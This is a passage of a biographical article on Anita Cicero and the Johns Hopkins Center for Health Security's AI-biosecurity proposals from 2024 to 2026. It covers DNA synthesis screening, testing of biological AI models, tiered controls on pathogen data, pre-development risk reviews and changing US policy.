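Earlier that year, the prominent biologists David Baker and George Church had proposed a simpler approach in Science. They argued that because a digital design cannot infect anyone, the government could leave AI models alone and control the step where someone turns a design into physical DNA.

Bloomfield and colleagues agreed that screening was essential but doubted that it would be enough on its own. "There's a lot of little holes in the dam," Cicero told TIME. In August 2024 no country required screening by law. The new American rule, due to take effect that October, covered only buyers with federal funding. Even a universal rule would not stop everyone, because people with enough skill can make genetic material without ordering it from a company that screens.

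The National Academies later came to a similar view, calling screening an "imperfect control point". Benchtop machines may eventually let laboratories make their own DNA, and screeners may not recognize a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in nature. Testing AI models wouldn't necessarily close these gaps, because a government can test only the models it has access to, and a determined group might use one developed abroad. The argument for both screening and testing is that each would catch some of what the other missed.

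### The August 2024 debate

Cicero discussed the proposal publicly on August 21, the day before the article appeared, in an online panel held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The panel is listed in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). The other speakers were Stephanie Guerra of the US AI Safety Institute and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who helps run George Mason University's graduate program in biodefense and wrote a book on the barriers to making biological weapons.

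Ouagrham-Gormley objected to the impression that AI had made such weapons easy to produce, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. Producing them was "very complex, very complicated", she said, and before regulating biological models, "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself". Cicero answered that people should listen to what AI developers expected of their next generation of models. She also raised the possibility that automated laboratories, or ones that customers control over the internet, could work toward a new pathogen by trial and error, reducing the expertise people would need.

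Listening to developers is reasonable, since they see new models first, but they also have a commercial interest in making their next product sound powerful. The published evidence in 2024 was thin. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), a June preprint whose authors included Cicero and Inglesby, reviewed two small studies. Neither found that people posing as attackers planned significantly better, in the statistical sense, with a leading language model than with a search engine. In one, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but the differences could have been due to chance. Nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a biological AI model.

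Ouagrham-Gormley was right that the capability was poorly understood. The Center had conceded part of her case in March, when it cited her book and noted that planning an attack is very different from having the skills to carry one out. The answer in the Science article was that nobody could forecast when dangerous capabilities would appear, while the ingredients for them "may already exist or soon will". The rules would also produce some of the knowledge she wanted, because they would require testing first and impose restrictions only if the results were bad.

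This narrowed the disagreement, but the two sides still differed over whether the government should compel developers to take part before anyone had demonstrated a danger. Testing a model also provides little evidence of how much practical laboratory skill an attacker would still need, which was Ouagrham-Gormley's main point.

All of these judgments were about the models of 2024. That year, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that existing models might not contribute substantially to making a pandemic pathogen, and Cicero told TIME that the risk could materialize "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less". Since then, scientists have used AI to design new, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that language models can give meaningful technical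 guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen, and cites controlled trials in which the models significantly helped people with modest scientific backgrounds. Viruses that infect bacteria are far simpler than those that cause pandemics, but the newer evidence supports Cicero's decision to plan for the next generation of models.

### Benefits, and the comment in Nature

Cicero told TIME that she did not want to "cut the industry off at the knees" and called the task a balancing act. The Center had published a report on the benefits, *AIxBio: Opportunities to Strengthen Health Security*, on August 6, 2024, about two weeks before the Science article, and published it again in February 2026. Elsewhere the Center has listed faster outbreak detection and quicker development of vaccines and medicines among the likely gains. In its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology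 (AIxBio)*, it named shortages of good data, computing power and people trained in both fields as the main obstacles.

According to the National Academies, researchers in early 2020 waited six weeks after the release of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence for an accurate structure of its spike protein, the target of most vaccines. AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. But restrictions on AI tools can also slow vaccine research. When vaccine researchers tried to use AlphaFold 3 against mpox, the developers' restrictions on viral sequences blocked them for several weeks. Any system of access limits, including the one proposed in Science, would need a way to give such researchers access quickly.

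In November 2024, Cicero and Inglesby returned to the subject in the journal Nature with Pannu and two researchers from RAND, a policy research organization. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) opened with work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists were testing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells. This was one of only a handful of such efforts, and Cicero and her coauthors argued that much more was needed. They called on governments to decide faster which risks mattered most and what adequate testing would involve, drawing on decades of experience with dangerous biological research. They also listed several capabilities of concern, meaning things a biological AI model can do that could help make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Within two weeks, the Center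 was using the list in its advice to the AI Safety Institute.

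## Data controls, earlier reviews and a new post, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 the Center mainly asked governments to test biological AI models after developers had built them. Over the next two years, Cicero and her colleagues worked out in more detail what the tests should look for, then proposed controls on training data. By June 2026 they wanted reviewers to examine some models before training.

### Capabilities of concern

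In May 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues took the first of these steps in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Cicero is the seventh of the paper's eight authors and Inglesby is the last. The paper starts from the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use laboratory research, which identified the experimental outcomes that called for a risk assessment. One category had nine kinds of outcome, such as making a pathogen more virulent or harder to detect. A second had four, all involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

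For each outcome, the authors described what an AI model might do to help bring it about. For example, the policy covered experiments that make a virus spread more easily, so the matching capability of concern is designing such a virus. They wanted evaluators to start with the pandemic category. They also listed fast laboratory methods for measuring dangerous traits, because developers could train later models on the results.

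Pannu and colleagues preferred this approach to testing models against a list of named pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it goes out of date and can create false confidence when scientists are able to combine parts of different organisms. But their own categories were still generic, and somebody had to turn each one into a standard test. They acknowledged that scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

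The legal basis for testing had meanwhile weakened. In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order, ending the duty to report the largest biological models. By May, developers had built genomic models above the order's threshold.

### Five levels of data

The next proposal was to control training data that could help AI systems cause deliberate harm. More than 100 researchers called for this in 2025, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues developed the idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science in February 2026. Cicero and Inglesby are among the 12 authors. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the 100 researchers had endorsed the new framework, but according to the Science paper's abstract they had endorsed the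 earlier appeal.

The case for data controls rests on evidence that models do worse on subjects missing from their training data. The restricted version of ESM3 did worse on viral proteins, and Evo 2, the successor to Evo, did worse on viruses that infect people, which its developers had again left out. As with Evo, other researchers then retrained the model with such data, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Controls on the data itself are meant to make such retraining harder.

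The fullest description of the levels is in a companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Cicero commented on a draft but is not an author. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4:

| Level | Type of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | Open |
| 1 | Genetic and protein data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
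| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, from virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, from virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the planned use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make viruses from potential pandemic families more dangerous than their natural forms | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

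Researchers using a secure environment of this kind send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. Medical researchers in England and the United States already study patient records this way, though not for training large AI models.

Most biological data would stay at level 0. The authors wanted any limits to be narrow because they value open data, which speeds up discovery and lets scientists check one another's work. The controls would apply only to newly created data, which makes them more practical because nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have copied. But developers could still train on whatever is already public. This probably weakens level 1 the most, because it covers ordinary viral sequences.

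The ranking also assumes that a model will need experimental results linking a virus's genes to its behavior before it can predict something like transmissibility. That may be wrong, because some models already predict how well a virus will fare from genetic sequences alone. If that approach works widely, the higher levels would cover the wrong data, and the authors accept that they would have to revise the framework.

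### Who would classify the data

In the companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that named the virus families, types of data and quantities they covered, so that scientists could apply them without much guesswork.

A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. Scientists who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body.

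The deadline and the right of appeal were meant to address problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have little or no way to challenge a refusal. The authors also thought it unwise to leave enforcement to an agency that pays for much of the research. They wanted the same rules to apply to privately funded scientists, as the Center had wanted for model testing in 2024. They also wanted public money for secure computing so that small laboratories could afford to comply. If Congress was slow to act, NIH could issue a first version of the rules.

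### The problem of outbreaks

A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raised the practical objection that much of the early research on the new coronavirus might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results well before WHO declared a pandemic in March.

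The Science article had addressed this problem by recommending that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak. The blog post countered that a panel would have had to make this decision in January 2020, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met. Even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines and tests.

This is a serious difficulty, and a faster panel would solve only part of it. The companion paper proposes lifting controls for a "significant and ongoing" outbreak, which is hard to recognize in its first weeks. The government could instead lift them automatically for any newly discovered human virus and reconsider later. But as Axios noted, high-risk data cannot be recalled once it is on the open web, so a mistaken exception could not be undone. The government could also approve many vaccine and public health researchers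 in advance, so that they could share restricted data from the first day. That would still be slower than posting a genome for everyone, since even the first sequence would be level 1 data.

### Reviewing a model before it exists

In June 2026, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argued for a risk-benefit review even earlier, before development begins. Moritz Hanke and Shrestha Rath wrote it with Cicero, Inglesby and Pannu, all at Johns Hopkins.

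Their main argument was that developers of biological models usually know what they are trying to build. A chatbot may acquire dangerous knowledge that nobody intended, but a team that sets out to predict how viruses change can say so in its grant application. A funder can then ask for precautions while they are still easy to take. For instance, developers have to leave out sensitive data before training.

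Consider two planned models. One would learn from harmless soil bacteria and look for enzymes useful to industry. The other would predict which mutations help a virus to evade immunity, as an existing model called EVEscape does. The review would have five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A review starts if developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on data from levels 1 to 4. The enzyme model meets neither condition, so its developers carry on as usual. The immune-evasion model meets the first because of its purpose, whatever data it uses.
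2. **Risk review.** Reviewers ask how serious the capability is, how likely the model is to achieve it and how many pathogens it would work on. The score rises if the model would outdo existing ones, if it learns from sensitive data that nobody else has, or if the developers intend to publish the weights. It falls if they plan safeguards.
3. **Benefit review.** The same predictions might help vaccine makers prepare for new variants. The developers would have to describe a public health use in the near term and how it would come about. Reviewers would also consider whether a less dangerous method could do the same job.
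4. **Combined score.** Reviewers bring the two results together, along with considerations that are hard to express as numbers.
5. **Proportionate mitigation.** Removing viral data could defeat the purpose of this model, so reviewers might prefer to limit access to vetted scientists. The developers could also promise in advance to restrict it if later tests showed that its abilities extended to viruses outside its training data. As a last resort, reviewers could advise against building the model.

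Hanke and colleagues did not apply this process to EVEscape or give a formula for the combined score. They described their paper as an initial framework for experts to fill in and test on real projects. The review would be voluntary at first and become a requirement for models with pandemic-level risks only if it proved workable.

The main condition in the 2024 Science article was a computing threshold. This trigger ignores size, so it would require a review of a small model with a worrying purpose but not of a huge one trained on harmless data. This suits biological models better, but what a developer can "reasonably" expect is a matter of opinion, whereas computing is easy to measure. In their paper on data levels, Bloomfield, Hanke, Pannu and their coauthors had criticized the older laboratory rules for this kind of vagueness. The data condition should be more objective if somebody first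 defines the levels precisely.

Hanke and colleagues cited an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models to show that developers had done little on their own. Fewer than 1.5 percent of the models had any safeguards against misuse. The figure sounds worse than it is, since models that pose no substantial risk don't need safeguards, and Hanke and colleagues think most existing models fall into that group. The share of high-risk models with safeguards would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give it.

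The authors were frank about the weaknesses of their plan:

- Experts may judge the same model differently, especially before it exists. At least two independent reviewers would consider each case, and an anonymous registry of past decisions would help to show where they disagreed.
- Academic scientists would be responsible for flagging their own models, and might keep quiet to protect their funding. A company's reviewers might put its commercial interests first.
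- Few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to do the work.
- Slow reviews could hold up useful research or drive it to countries with weaker oversight.

The conflict of interest is probably the most serious of these. Extra reviewers cannot assess a model that its developer never reports. The paper's best answer is to have funders check for themselves when they read grant applications, but by the paper's own account many lack the expertise. A company spending its own money also has no outside funder to do the checking.

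### US policy in 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was replacing the 2024 laboratory policy on which much of this work was based. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House issued an executive order titled "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research" on May 5, 2025. It directed officials to revise or replace the policy and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful.

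The administration also prepared an AI Action Plan. That March, Cicero helped write the Center's advice on it, *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025). The finished plan came out in July and warned that AI could open new ways to make harmful pathogens. On August 6, the Center published *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which Melissa Hopkins wrote alone. The first provision it describes is a requirement that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers with robust screening. The plan also called for a way to enforce this.

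On December 17, 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology. Its chairman, Representative John Joyce, said the government had to keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. The Center's witness was Jassi Pannu, a colleague of Cicero and Inglesby, whose statement appears in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025).

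When Hanke and colleagues published their proposal in June 2026, the replacement for the 2024 policy had not yet appeared. The White House approved it on July 20, and NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it eight days later. Under the new policy, the government will no longer fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result (United States Government, 2026). An independent body must review projects that might fall under this ban. Scientists must weigh risks and benefits before they apply for funding, and the policy covers dangerous properties in general instead of a fixed list of pathogens. Both features resemble what the Center's authors had recommended for AI models.

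The policy does much less about AI itself. It applies if scientists plan to make or alter a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of new models, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The 2024 policy recommended voluntary reviews of models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen, but the new one has no equivalent. Instead, an interagency group will monitor the field, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also reported. The developers of an immune-evasion model could therefore train it without any federal review of its misuse risks, as long as nobody made the viruses it described.

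Scientists objected mostly to the laboratory rules. Gigi Gronvall, Cicero's longtime colleague, thought the policy would discourage infectious disease research in general, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favored stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Much depends on the detailed guidance that the policy required funding agencies to issue by mid-November 2026.

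Two other changes affect the Center's proposals. Hanke and colleagues had suggested an NIH project to modernize biosafety rules as a route for the reviews they proposed. On August 19, NIH (2026) published a draft policy from that project that would extend its main guidelines from genetic engineering to all biohazards. The government has also issued a new policy on synthesis screening. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy covers only recipients of federal money. Inglesby asked Congress in 2023 to close the same gap. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other technology executives and scientists in calling for mandatory screening.

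### From deputy director to senior strategic advisor

Cicero's title changed before the summer of 2026, and by July 13 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security listed her as Senior Strategic Advisor. Five days later, WHO's page *Anita Cicero* still listed her as the Center's deputy director. WHO had probably not updated its page, and the Center's is the better guide to her current post.

There seems to have been no public announcement of the change, so its date, the reason for it and the name of any successor are unknown. It is also unclear how much her work has changed, because both pages describe her duties in the same words. The Center may have changed the title and left the older description in place. She was still publishing, and her profile lists the paper on risk-benefit reviews among her recent work, along with a June 2026 publication on how the United States tracks the genetics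 of pathogens.
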